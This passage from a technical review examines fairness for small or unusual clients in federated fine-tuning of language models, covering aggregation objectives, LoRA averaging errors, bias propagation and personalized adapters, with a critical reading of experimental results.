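More data would not help if the shares stayed the same. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) prove this in *Agnostic Federated Learning* with two equally large clients that receive the same input. The right label is always 1 at the first client, but is 0 half the time at the second. The model with the lowest average loss gives label 1 a probability of 3/4. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, and it averages 0.29 at the first client and 0.84 at the second. A model that gives label 1 a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 at both. That is 0.14 lower for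 the second client, and the difference remains even with unlimited examples.

Mohri and colleagues also question treating the training mix as the target. A phone may take part in training only when it is charging and online, so the training data may not represent the people who use the model.

### Client drift

The calculation above assumes that training finds the lowest weighted loss. Federated averaging often doesn't, because clients take many training steps on their own data between averages. In what is called client drift, each step moves a client's model closer to the parameters that best fit its own data and often further from those that best fit the federation as a whole.

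Two clients with equal weights and losses $w^2$ and $9(w-d)^2$ have the lowest average loss at $w = 0.9d$, because the second client's loss rises more steeply. If each client sends its update after one small step, the shared model converges to this value. But if each trains until it reaches its own best value, they send back 0 and $d$, which the server averages to $0.5d$ in every round. The average loss is then $1.25d^2$, compared with $0.45d^2$ at $w = 0.9d$.

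Drift can shrink a small client's influence further. The city hospital has 19 times as many records as the clinic, so it takes 19 times as many steps in one pass. If the steps are small, its update is up to 19 times as long, and the server gives that update 19 times the weight. The model settles where $0.95^2 w = 0.05^2(d-w)$, so the clinic's effective weight falls from 5% to about 0.3%. The effect fades with longer local training because both clients get close to their own best values.

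There are several ways to limit drift. FedProx adds a penalty to each client's loss for moving far from the weights $w_t$ that the server sent out:

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

SCAFFOLD corrects each local step using an estimate of how much the client's update direction differs from the average. Such methods make training steadier, but they still weight clients by size. Even without any drift, the clinic would be $0.95d$ from its best value.

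### Why averaging LoRA's matrices goes wrong

LoRA adapters add another error. The change to client $i$'s model is the product $B_i A_i$, so the server should average the products, but in the plain version it averages the matrices separately:

$$\Big(\sum_i p_i B_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i p_i A_i\Big) \neq \sum_i p_i B_i A_i$$

If each matrix holds only one number, one client might learn $B = 1$ and $A = 3$ while another learns $B = 3$ and $A = 1$. Both updates are $BA = 3$. Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately gives 2 for each, so the shared model gets an update of 4 instead of 3.

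The server could average the products instead, but *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) explains that the server can't then split the result back into one $A$ and one $B$ for the next round. An average of ten rank-4 products can have a rank of 40, which rank-4 matrices can't hold without losing information.

*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (Gupta, Shanker and Sethi, 2026) shows that averaging $A$ and $B$ separately gives each client's own product a weight of $p_i^2$. This hurts small clients such as the clinic, whose weight would drop from 0.05 to 0.0025. The rest of the clinic's influence goes into mixed products, such as the hospital's $B$ times the clinic's $A$, which no client trained.

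That makes the loss look worse than it usually is. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, start from the matrices $B$ and $A$ that all clients share at the beginning of a round, and write each client's changes as $\Delta B_i$ and $\Delta A_i$. The averaged product is then

$$BA + \sum_i p_i\,\Delta B_i A + B\sum_i p_i\,\Delta A_i + \Big(\sum_i p_i\,\Delta B_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i p_i\,\Delta A_i\Big)$$

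The clinic keeps its full 5% weight in the two middle terms. Only the last term is wrong; it should be $\sum_i p_i\,\Delta B_i \Delta A_i$. The last term multiplies one change by another, so it is small when clients train briefly, but it can grow when they take more local steps or their data differ more.

Ma and colleagues remove the error by freezing parts of the matrices. In each round, either a column of $B$ or the matching row of $A$ may change, but not both, so the last term is always zero. On English language-understanding tests with 25 simulated clients, their method averaged 79.7%, compared with 76.7% for plain separate averaging. But none of the earlier methods that avoid the error beat plain averaging. A version of their own method that trains only $B$ also avoids the error, but it scored 75.3%. Freezing useful weights can evidently lower scores more than the error does.

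The error mattered more when clients trained adapters of different ranks, as they might if some had weaker computers. Accuracy with plain averaging then fell to 67.2%, while the new method stayed at 79.6%. All of these are overall accuracies, so they don't measure how much a small client would gain.

### Eight languages, eight clients

Sant and colleagues' study of eight languages isolates the effect of heterogeneous data, because all eight clients had the same amount of data and so the same weight. They trained LoRA adapters for Salamandra, a 2-billion-parameter model pretrained on 35 European languages. The training data were translations of Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers. In the most mixed setting, only 15% of a client's examples were in its main language, so all eight clients had nearly the same mix.

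For comparison, they trained a separate local model on each language and one model on all the data pooled. The table gives ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording appears in the same order in a reference answer. A perfect match scores 1. The test had 501 questions per language.

| Language | Base model | Local model for that language | Federated, single-language clients | Federated, mixed clients | Pooled data |
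|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.307 | 0.351 | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.353 |
| Spanish | 0.215 | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.242 | 0.258 |
| German | 0.170 | 0.212 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.223 |
| Catalan | 0.207 | 0.253 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.260 |
| Danish | 0.160 | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.211 | 0.231 |
| Serbian | 0.074 | 0.207 | 0.162 | 0.194 | 0.203 |
| Croatian | 0.126 | 0.211 | 0.174 | 0.197 | 0.217 |
| Basque | 0.080 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.147 |
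| **Mean** | 0.167 | 0.232 | 0.203 | 0.221 | 0.237 |

Spreading the languages across clients raised the mean from 0.203 to 0.221, closing about half of the gap with training on pooled data. Drift likely explains the difference, since clients with similar data update the model in similar directions.

The improvement came with much longer training. The mixed clients needed 75,700 training steps, compared with 11,200 for the single-language clients and about 183,000 for pooled training. Each client stopped when the shared model no longer improved on that client's validation data. Sant and colleagues think the single-language clients stalled early at a poor compromise, which would be consistent with drift, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of longer training.

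The low-resource languages (Serbian, Croatian and Basque) gained the most from mixing. Their average score rose by 16%, from 0.149 to 0.173, compared with 7.5% for Catalan and Danish and 4.8% for English, Spanish and German. Basque still had the lowest score in every column after the base model's. The measure may partly explain this, because Basque expresses a lot of grammar through word endings and ROUGE-L gives no credit for a word with the wrong ending.

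In all eight languages, a client that trained alone got a better model for its own language than any federated setting gave it. Basque scored 0.143 with local training and at most 0.127 with federated training. Sant and colleagues report that the federated models beat the average local model, but that average includes each local model's performance in other languages, such as the Danish model's in Serbian, which is irrelevant to a Danish client. The federation's advantages were that it produced one model for all eight languages and took less training. The eight local models needed 481,400 steps in total, though under a more patient stopping rule.

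Every client here had almost 49,000 examples, enough to train alone. A client with 200 might well have found the federation more useful.

Some of the low scores may reflect a change of alphabet rather than wrong answers. Tuning on Serbian cut the Croatian score on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, from 0.126 to 0.024. But a second score, which compares the meanings of words as a language model represents them, rose from 0.856 to 0.869. Tuning on Croatian had the same effect on Serbian, where ROUGE-L fell from 0.074 to 0.028 and the second score rose slightly. The two languages are very close, but Serbian often uses the Cyrillic alphabet while Croatian uses the Latin one. If the tuned model answered Croatian questions in Cyrillic, almost no words would match the reference even where the meaning was right, though the answers would still be useless to a reader who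 can't read Cyrillic.

The translated data also overlap, so a question in the Basque test may appear in English in another client's training data. This could inflate the pooled and federated models' scores relative to those of the local models.

### Objectives that protect the worst-off

The remedies so far try to reach the size-weighted average more accurately. Another approach is to change what training aims for.

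Mohri and colleagues propose the minimax objective, which they call agnostic federated learning because it makes no assumption about which mix of clients the model will serve. With $F_k$ for the loss of client $k$, it is

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ are positive or zero and add up to one. The highest loss for any mix is always the loss of the worst-off client, so this is the client-fairness objective in another form. The algorithm alternates two moves. It changes the model to lower the weighted loss, then shifts weight towards the clients whose loss is high.

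According to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021), the original algorithm suits a few clients with many samples each, and running it on phones would take a few hundred thousand rounds. It would be a better fit for a federation of hospitals.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, offer a compromise called q-fair federated learning, or q-FFL:

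$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

Here $p_k$ is usually the client's share of the data. Differentiating the objective gives each client's gradient a weight of $p_k F_k^q$, so clients with higher losses have more influence. At $q = 0$ this is ordinary size weighting, and as $q$ grows the objective approaches minimax.

Suppose two clients have losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and equal client weights $p_k$. At $q = 2$ the loss-based weights are $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and $1.0^2 = 1$, so the worse client gets $1/1.04$, or about 96%, of the total weight. If $p_k$ is instead proportional to data size and the worse client holds only 5% of the data, the weights are $0.95 \times 0.04 = 0.038$ and $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, and it gets about 57%. A very small client therefore needs a high $q$ to offset its size. As the worse client's loss falls during training, so does its weight.

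For the city hospital and the rural clinic, the objectives give these results:

| Objective | Position of the model | Hospital's excess loss | Clinic's excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted average | $0.05d$ | $0.0025d^2$ | $0.90d^2$ |
| q-FFL, $q = 1$ | $0.27d$ | $0.07d^2$ | $0.53d^2$ |
| q-FFL, $q = 2$ | $0.36d$ | $0.13d^2$ | $0.41d^2$ |
| Minimax | $0.50d$ | $0.25d^2$ | $0.25d^2$ |

Li and colleagues found that q-FFL substantially raised accuracy for the worst-off devices and barely changed the average. With data from vehicle sensors, accuracy for the worst tenth of devices rose from 43.0% to 69.9%, while the best tenth lost less than two points. The gains on text were smaller. Accuracy for the worst tenth rose from 15.9% to 23.0% in classifying tweets by sentiment, and from 39.7% to 42.1% in predicting the next letter of Shakespeare's plays. The models were small and predate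 large language models.

A third objective penalises differences between clients directly. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, study this variance-regularised loss, where $F$ is the plain average of the $n$ clients' losses:

$$\min_w \; F(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F_i(w) - F(w)\big)^2$$

Penalising differences between clients' losses is closely related to q-FFL. With equal client weights and $q = 1$, q-FFL minimises half the mean of the squared losses, which equals half the square of the average loss plus half the variance of the losses. Kharaghani and colleagues also propose penalising differences between the clients' gradients instead. They report that this made accuracy more even across clients while average accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

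### Levelling down

Training can satisfy an objective that rewards equality by making performance worse for the better-off clients. In Sant and colleagues' results, for example, the model tuned only on Basque had the most even scores of all their models across the eight languages, but its mean was just 0.191, and its English score had dropped from 0.307 to 0.273.

The variance penalty can push up the loss of a client that is already doing well. Differentiating the penalized objective gives each client a weight proportional to $1 + \lambda(F_i - F)$, where $F_i$ is the client's loss and $F$ is the average. With losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the average is 0.6, so the better client's weight is $1 - 0.4\lambda$, which is negative once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. In q-FFL and minimax, no client's weight can be negative.

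Kharaghani and colleagues define fairness in a way that rules out models that are equally bad for every client. They compare only models whose average loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable, and among those they prefer the one whose loss has the least variance across clients. But the tolerance limits only the average loss, not the loss of any particular client. With ten clients, one client's loss could rise by $10\varepsilon$ while the others' stayed the same.

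Mohri and colleagues reply that minimax does not make other groups worse off unless this helps the worst-off group. That is true, but minimax can forgo a large improvement for one group to prevent a small increase in another's loss. In their example with two labels, assigning each label a probability of 1/2 gives both clients a loss of 0.69. Raising one probability to 0.6 would cut the first client's loss to 0.51 and raise the second's only to 0.71. Minimax keeps both probabilities at 1/2, even though the second client's labels are random with equal odds and no model could get its loss below 0.69.

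Li and colleagues saw similar diminishing returns in classifying pictures of clothes. A moderate $q$ raised accuracy on shirts, the worst category, from 66.0% to 74.2%, and lowered it on pullovers and T-shirts by about 5.5 points each. A higher $q$ added only half a point for shirts and lowered accuracy on pullovers and T-shirts by another 1.0 and 1.7 points. Since $q$ is adjustable, a federation can stop at the moderate value, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the hospital's patients to gain one point for the clinic's.

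### Noise from tiny clients

Giving more weight to a client with 200 records also gives more weight to whatever is odd about those records. Mohri and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data. One of its terms grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{m_k}}$$

where $m_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds. For nine hospitals with 30,000 records and one with 200, this is 0.0019 under size weights and 0.0073 under equal weights. If all the weight falls on the small hospital, as minimax allows, it rises to 0.071, about 37 times the first figure.

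They propose subtracting a penalty from the quantity maximised over $\lambda$, so that the weights can't move too far from the clients' shares of the data. This reduces the noise but also weakens the protection. They also suggest treating each cluster of similar clients as a single client, which might work for village clinics that serve the same dialect.

Counting every client equally has the same problem. Li and colleagues found that it made accuracy more uniform than q-FFL did on the training data but less uniform on new data, probably because the model overfitted to devices with very few examples. In Naseer and Shoaib's experiment, weighting clients by the inverse of their size still did not close the gap for the worst client.

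Li and colleagues argue that q-FFL copes better because a client loses weight as soon as its loss becomes small. But that loss is measured on the client's training data. If the model has memorised the small hospital's 200 records, the loss on them will be low, and the hospital will lose weight while its new patients are getting poor results.

### Stereotypes that spread through the shared model

High loss can also come from prejudice in the data. If one client's records are full of stereotypes that the shared model doesn't reproduce, the model will fit them badly, and minimax or q-FFL will give that client more weight. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses only bias from the training procedure, not bias in the data.

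Zhao, Fang and colleagues, in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured how much such data affect a shared model. They used three clients and four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Some clients had ordinary instructions and answers, while others had stereotyped answers about gender, race or religion. One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time, so the scores are distances from 50.

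Averaged over the four models, the distance was 17.8 before training and 16.8 after federated averaging with three clean clients. When one of the three clients was biased, it was 19.3, worse than before training. Oddly, the distance was lower, about 18.5, with two or three biased clients. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models struggle to reconcile conflicting data, but the difference is less than a point, averaged over three runs, and may be chance.

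They also state that bias was 5–7% higher when every client had a mix of clean and biased data than when some clients had only biased data. But their own figures for FedAdam, a variant in which the server adapts its step size, show the opposite, with all four models less biased on both tests when clients had mixed data.

To reduce the bias, the method gives each client a weight that shrinks exponentially with the bias of its update, $e^{-\lambda b_i}$, scaled so that the weights sum to one. With one biased client of three, this lowered the distance under federated averaging in all four models, for instance from 21.1 to 20.0 in LLaMA 3 and from 17.5 to 15.1 in the smallest model, Gemma 2. The server scores the updates with the same two benchmarks later used to evaluate the method, which makes it look better than it might on other kinds of bias.

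Part of the gain may simply come from smaller updates. The published formula multiplies the new weights by the clients' shares of the data and doesn't rescale the result. If three clients are equally biased, the total weight is one third, so each round moves the model only a third as far as ordinary averaging would. Consistent with this, all four models ended up within 0.8 points of their scores before training. A fair test would compare the method with ordinary averaging that takes equally small steps.

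This weighting also conflicts with objectives that protect the worst-off. Giving less weight to a hospital whose notes contain stereotypes makes the model fit those notes less well, but the hospital's patients still need a model that can process the notes accurately.

### Clients that gain nothing from taking part

Since each of the eight languages did better with a local model, a well-supplied client may have little incentive to join a federation. Fairness rules can weaken that incentive further for some clients. *Benefits of the federation?* (Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2025) points out that most methods reduce bias for one attribute with two values, such as sex. A client concerned about a different attribute may contribute its updates and see no improvement in accuracy or the kind of fairness it needs.

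Minimax provides no guarantee for such clients, because its objective does not account for how well each client would have done alone. In the two-client example, the hospital had an excess loss of zero before it joined and $0.25d^2$ afterwards.

Li and colleagues suggest training several shared models with different values of $q$ and letting each device keep the one that does best on its own validation data. They report further gains from this method. A client could also include its own local model in the comparison, and would then risk little more than wasted training time and computation. However, a hospital with 200 records can spare few of them for the comparison, so it might easily pick the wrong model.

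## Personal models and the client with too little data

A client can also combine a local model with the shared one. How much weight the client should give its own data depends on how many examples it has and how badly the shared model fits that data.

### How far to trust local data

Suppose a clinic needs to estimate one number, such as the best value of a single weight. Its local estimate is an average over $n$ examples. That estimate is right on average but noisy, with a variance of $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the variance of one example. The shared model's value rests on everyone's data, so it has hardly any noise, but for this clinic it is off by a fixed amount $b$. If the clinic gives its local estimate a weight of $a$ and the shared value a weight of $1-a$, the expected squared error is

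$$a^2\,\frac{s^2}{n} + (1-a)^2\, b^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best local weight:

$$a = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + s^2/n}$$

With $s^2 = 10$ and $b^2 = 0.1$, the results are:

| Examples | Best local weight | Error, shared model alone | Error, local estimate alone | Error, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.033 |
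| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0048 |

A clinic with 20 examples that relies only on its own data has five times the error of the shared model, and even the best mix is only a sixth better than that model. A clinic with 2,000 examples hardly needs the others. This agrees with the eight-language study, in which clients with almost 49,000 examples each did best on their own.

The clinic doesn't know $b$. It can compare its local estimate with the shared value, but the squared difference averages $b^2 + s^2/n$. With 20 examples, that average is 0.6, of which 0.5 is noise. The clinic could assume that it differs from the shared model about as much as other clients do, but a clinic whose patients write in a dialect that the other clients rarely see may differ far more. If its true $b^2$ is 1 and it uses the local weight of 0.17 that suits a typical client, its expected error is 0.71. The best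 weight, 0.67, would reduce the expected error to 0.33.

### Ditto's pull towards the shared model

The best-known way to apply this idea to a whole model is Ditto. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, have each client $k$ train a personal model $v_k$ on its own loss $F_k$, with a penalty for moving away from the shared model $w$:

$$\min_{v_k}\; F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w \rVert^2$$

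The personal model is purely local at $\lambda = 0$ and approaches the shared model as $\lambda$ grows. Clients train the shared model by ordinary federated averaging. In each round, each participating client also takes a few gradient steps on its personal model, $v_k \leftarrow v_k - \eta\,(\nabla F_k(v_k) + \lambda (v_k - w))$, and does not share the result.

FedProx has a similar penalty but uses it to train a single shared model. In Ditto, the personal models do not influence the shared one.

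For the clinic's one-number problem, a penalty of $\lambda$ gives the local estimate a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$. The best $\lambda$ is therefore $s^2/(n b^2)$, which is 5 with 20 examples and 0.05 with 2,000. Li and colleagues prove the same result for clients whose true values vary around a common mean with variance $b^2$, if none of them is malicious. They also prove that this $\lambda$ makes the errors more even across clients than any other value does.

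In the Ditto experiments, devices chose $\lambda$ using their own validation data, and those with fewer than four validation examples used a fixed value of 1. On handwritten character recognition, average accuracy was 62.8% for local models, 80.4% for the shared model and 83.6% for Ditto. On celebrity photographs, it was 69.2%, 91.1% and 91.4%. Most of Ditto's improvement over local training therefore came from sharing. Fine-tuning the finished shared model on each device reached 81.5% on the characters and 91.2% on the photographs.

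### A shared adapter plus a local one

LoRA offers another way to mix. In FedDPA, which Yang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-Personalizing Adapter for Federated Foundation Models*, introduced, each client has two adapters. All the clients train the global adapter together, and each client trains a local adapter on its own data. When the model is in use, the method sets the balance between them separately for every input $x$. In outline, the adapted weights are

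$$W = W_0 + (1-\alpha(x))\,B_{g}A_{g} + \alpha(x)\,B_{l}A_{l}$$

where $g$ marks the global adapter, $l$ the local one, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The balance varies because a client may receive inputs unlike its training data. If a clinic with few dialect speakers gets a message in dialect, for example, the global adapter may know more about it than the local one.

Later designs change how the two adapters learn. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) trains both at once, with a penalty for learning the same features. In *FedLAFP*, Yi, Gu and colleagues (2026) have each client learn how to weight the two adapters in every layer, starting from equal weights. They also give the local adapter more freedom than ordinary LoRA allows. *FedLAFP* averaged 86.9% on four image tasks, 1.3 points above the best alternative.

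Neither change obviously suits a client with 20 examples. If the local adapter memorises them, the training loss falls, and a client that learns its weights from that loss may rely too much on the local adapter. The accuracy gains may also come partly from the test setup. Yi and colleagues gave each client the same label mix in its training and test data, so a personal model could gain accuracy just by learning which labels are common for its client.

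### One adapter for each group of clients

A small client may do better to share an adapter with clients like itself than with everyone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning*, propose a method for this called FedLEASE:

1. Each client briefly trains a LoRA adapter alone and sends it to the server.
2. The server compares the clients' $B$ matrices by cosine similarity. In a small test, clients with the same task had similar $B$ matrices, while the $A$ matrices showed no such pattern.
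3. The server tries dividing the clients into two groups, three groups and so on, and keeps the division in which clients are most similar to their own group compared with the nearest other group.
4. It averages the adapters within each group, so that each group has one.
5. Clients receive every group's adapter but train only their own group's. A small network, the router, decides which adapters to use for each input and how much weight each gets.

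With three groups, the router produces five scores, three for the client's own adapter and one for each of the other two groups' adapters. It uses the top three scores, and since only two belong to other groups, the client's own adapter is always used. The router can leave out the other adapters when they don't help.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 16 clients, four for each of four English classification tasks. They used RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million parameters.

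| Adapters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One for all clients, rank 4 | 82.0% |
| One for all clients, rank 16 | 83.8% |
| One per client | 80.7% |
| One per group, always using two | 85.9% |
| One per group, with the full router | 87.8% |

Giving each client its own adapter worked worst. The clients also had different amounts of data. MRPC, a dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, has about 3,700 training examples, or about 900 per client. Accuracy on MRPC rose from 76.4% with plain federated averaging to 86.9% with FedLEASE. But clients with QQP, a dataset of question pairs about a hundred times larger, gained nearly as much, so FedLEASE doesn't seem to favour small clients in particular.

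The result also holds for a larger generative model. Eight clients with 600 examples each fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on four text tasks, two clients per task. On ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score like ROUGE-L, a single shared adapter averaged 57.3, FedDPA 59.8 and FedLEASE 61.7. Because every client had the same amount of data, the experiment does not test how these methods serve a client with much less data than the others.

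A client with 20 examples could end up in the wrong group, because its adapter would be mostly noise after a brief round of local training. *FedHFT* (Ilhan, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by letting a client belong partly to several groups and starting its training from a mix of their adapters. FedLEASE also never considers a single group, so it would split even identical clients. Bian and colleagues fix this by having clients share a layer's adapter until their differences exceed a threshold. Everyone can then share the early layers while the later ones divide into more and more groups. With 20 clients and 1,000 examples each, their method averaged 92.4% on four English tasks, compared with 91.2% for FedLEASE, 90.2% for FedDPA and 87.2% for one shared adapter.

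The clients in these experiments differed in task or label mix, so the same method might not group together clinics that serve the same dialect. Two cancer centres whose patients speak different dialects could easily have more similar adapters than a cancer centre and a maternity ward in the same town.

### A pretrained model with a wider gap

These methods also depend on the base model. In their news experiment, published in May 2026, Naseer and Shoaib compared DistilBERT, fine-tuned with LoRA, with TextCNN, a small network of 2.7 million parameters with no pretraining. At $\alpha = 0.1$, their most uneven split, pretraining helped least where data were scarcest, the opposite of what one would expect. "Gap" is the average accuracy minus the worst client's accuracy, in percentage points.

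| Texts | Model | Average accuracy | Worst client | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | TextCNN | 86.6% | 54.5% | 32.2 |
| News articles | DistilBERT | 80.8% | 30.7% | 50.1 |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | TextCNN | 63.2% | 0.0% | 63.2 |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | DistilBERT | 61.7% | 18.6% | 43.1 |

On tweets the pretrained model had the smaller gap, so the result depended on the data even within the study. The study also used only one random split of each data set, and in each round it trained TextCNN for five passes through the local data but DistilBERT for one.

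The comparison at $\alpha = 0.1$ is also hard to trust because Naseer and Shoaib probably did not score DistilBERT and TextCNN in the same way. They report that they tested the model for each client on all test articles whose topics that client holds. With milder splits ($\alpha = 1$ and above), practically every client holds every topic, so all clients have the same test and the same shared model, and the gap must be zero. It was exactly zero for DistilBERT but 3.1 to 13.2 points for TextCNN.

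### A follow-up with the opposite result

In September 2026, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues reported a larger study of 313 training runs in *Perplexity Predicts Protection*. They compared three models of nearly equal size, pretrained on different kinds of text: RoBERTa on general web text, BERTweet on tweets, and PubMedBERT on medical abstracts. They trained each model to classify news articles, tweets and sentences from medical abstracts. Each data set had 20,000 training examples split among ten clients, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the smallest client typically had about 20 examples. They ran every pairing of model and data set on five random splits, and trained TextCNN on the same splits for comparison. This time the pretrained models and TextCNN all made one local pass per round.

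They also changed the score. If a client holds only sports articles and its test contains nothing else, a model that always answers "sport" gets full marks without having learned anything. The new score uses the test articles from all topics. For each topic the client holds, it combines precision $P$ (how many of the model's "sport" answers are right) with recall $R$ (how many of the sports articles it finds):

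$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The client's score is the average over its topics. Always answering "sport" still finds every sports article, but with four equally common topics only a quarter of the answers are right, so $F_1$ is 0.4 instead of 1. The correction is weaker for tweets, which have two labels. A client with one label would still get about 0.67 from a constant guess, slightly more than TextCNN's worst-client score of 0.640.

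The table gives the change in the worst client's score when a pretrained model replaced TextCNN. Lower perplexity means better predictions of the text.

| Texts | Base model | Perplexity per word | Change in worst-client score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | RoBERTa | 25.4 | +0.124 |
| News | BERTweet | 65.0 | +0.111 |
| News | DistilBERT | 76.6 | +0.091 |
| News | PubMedBERT | 221.8 | +0.017 |
| Tweets | RoBERTa | 161.5 | +0.074 |
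| Tweets | BERTweet | 222.3 | +0.049 |
| Tweets | PubMedBERT | 2,458.9 | +0.015 |
| Medical abstracts | PubMedBERT | 10.4 | +0.208 |
| Medical abstracts | RoBERTa | 44.9 | +0.140 |
| Medical abstracts | BERTweet | 171.9 | −0.019 |

Nine of the ten changes are positive, and the tenth is too small to distinguish from zero. But only the two largest, both on medical abstracts, remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The improvement for DistilBERT on news, which had looked bad in May, could be due to chance ($p = 0.11$). The follow-up gives good reason to drop the claim that pretraining harms the worst-off client, and moderate evidence that a well-matched model helps. Naseer and colleagues can't tell which of the changes they made reversed the result.

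RoBERTa helped more on news when the smallest client had less data. The benefit was 0.083 with 120,000 training articles, 0.124 with 20,000, and 0.740 with 20,000 divided among 50 clients. In that last setting, TextCNN's worst client scored zero on two of the five splits.

### Choosing a base model by perplexity

Within each data set, the lower a model's perplexity, the more it helped the worst client. Across the nine original pairings the rank correlation was −0.87. Measuring perplexity requires no federated training and no labels. Naseer and colleagues took 1,500 texts, hid 15% of the tokens, and recorded the model's average loss $\bar{\ell}$ in guessing them. Since tokenizers split words into different numbers of tokens, they multiplied the loss by the average number of tokens per word, $f$:

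$$\text{perplexity per word} = e^{f\,\bar{\ell}}$$

They found this pattern only after their first prediction had failed. Before the main runs, they had committed to a different measure, which subtracts each model's and each data set's average to capture how well a model suits a particular kind of text relative to its usual performance. The prediction required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 with $p$ below 0.05. The correlation was 0.617, but $p$ was 0.077. Subtracting the averages had hidden RoBERTa's good performance on most texts, including medical ones.

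After switching to plain perplexity, they tested it on DistilBERT, which they had left out of the analysis. They predicted an improvement between 0.017 and 0.111 and found 0.091. This only test is fairly loose, because those limits are the results for the two models with the nearest perplexities. The nine pairings also reuse three models and three data sets, which makes the correlation look more certain than it is.

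Perplexity predicted the average client's score just as well, so it may identify the better model overall rather than one that protects small clients. It is still an easy check, and it would make sense for a federation worried about AAE to measure perplexity on AAE notes separately, because a sample of all the text would contain few of them. The study did not test this, and it covered only English texts, classification tasks and models with at most 125 million parameters.

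### Why Ditto stayed close to local training

Naseer and colleagues also tested whether Ditto helps the worst-off client, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1, 1 and 10. The scores below are again differences from the score of TextCNN trained with federated averaging. They are for the base model closest to each data set, or BERTweet for tweets. The last column shows how far Ditto moved from local training towards the shared model.

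| Texts | Local training only | Ditto, best $\lambda$ | Shared model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | −0.584 | −0.498 | +0.124 | 12% |
| Tweets | −0.476 | −0.448 | +0.049 | 5% |
| Medical abstracts | −0.221 | about −0.20 | +0.208 | 4% |

So the client that Ditto should help would have been far better off with the plain shared model. Part of the difference arises because clients are scored on articles from everywhere. A personal model trained mostly on sport will make more mistakes on those articles, even if it does well on the client's own. When the researchers scored clients on their own held-out data instead, Ditto recovered 0%, −22% and 23% of the gap. These results are no clearer, because a client with 20 training examples has only two or three for testing.

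Their explanation is that a model fitted to 20 examples is poor and that pulling it towards a good one barely helps. The mixing formula suggests that this explanation is incomplete. A client with little data should stay near the shared model, and its personal model would then score about the same as the shared one. In the one-number problem, $\lambda = 10$ gives the local estimate a weight of only 0.09.

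Too little training could also explain the result. With batches of 32, a client with 20 examples takes one step per pass over its data. If its personal model makes one pass in each of the 30 rounds, it takes only 30 steps, which may be too few to bring it close to the shared model, however strong the pull. Fine-tuning the finished shared model would avoid this problem because training would start from that model. Li and colleagues describe this as another way to solve Ditto's objective, but the follow-up did not include it. The experiment therefore suggests that a very small client should not replace the shared model with a personal one by default, but it doesn't show that every kind of personal model would serve such a client badly.

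### Do large clients overwrite small ones?

In May, Naseer and Shoaib suggested that the small client's updates conflict with those of the other clients, so each round of averaging undoes what the small client has learned. The follow-up measured the cosine similarity between the smallest client's update and the combined one. It averaged 0.013 and never fell below −0.025, so the two updates were nearly at right angles rather than opposed.

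This is evidence against a strong conflict, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. An adapter has hundreds of thousands of parameters, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular. An update from 20 examples is noisy, so it would probably look unrelated to the average whether or not the client's needs differed. The study also varied only the mix of labels, and a client with a different dialect might conflict more with the others.

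If small clients merely have too little influence, giving them more weight should help. Both studies tried weights that decrease with a client's size $n_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{(1/n_k)^{\beta}}{\sum_j (1/n_j)^{\beta}}$$

The smallest client in the May study has 118 articles and the largest has 34,742. At $\beta = 0.5$, the smallest gets 17 times the weight of the largest. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gets 1.8 times the weight, which is close to equal weighting. The May paper's text describes 0.1 as the stronger setting, but by its own formula 0.5 is stronger. After 20 rounds, the worst client's accuracy was 20.5% with ordinary size weights, 19.6% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 17.4% at $\beta = 0.5$. These differences mean little, because the worst client's accuracy swung between 15% and 32% from round 15 onwards.

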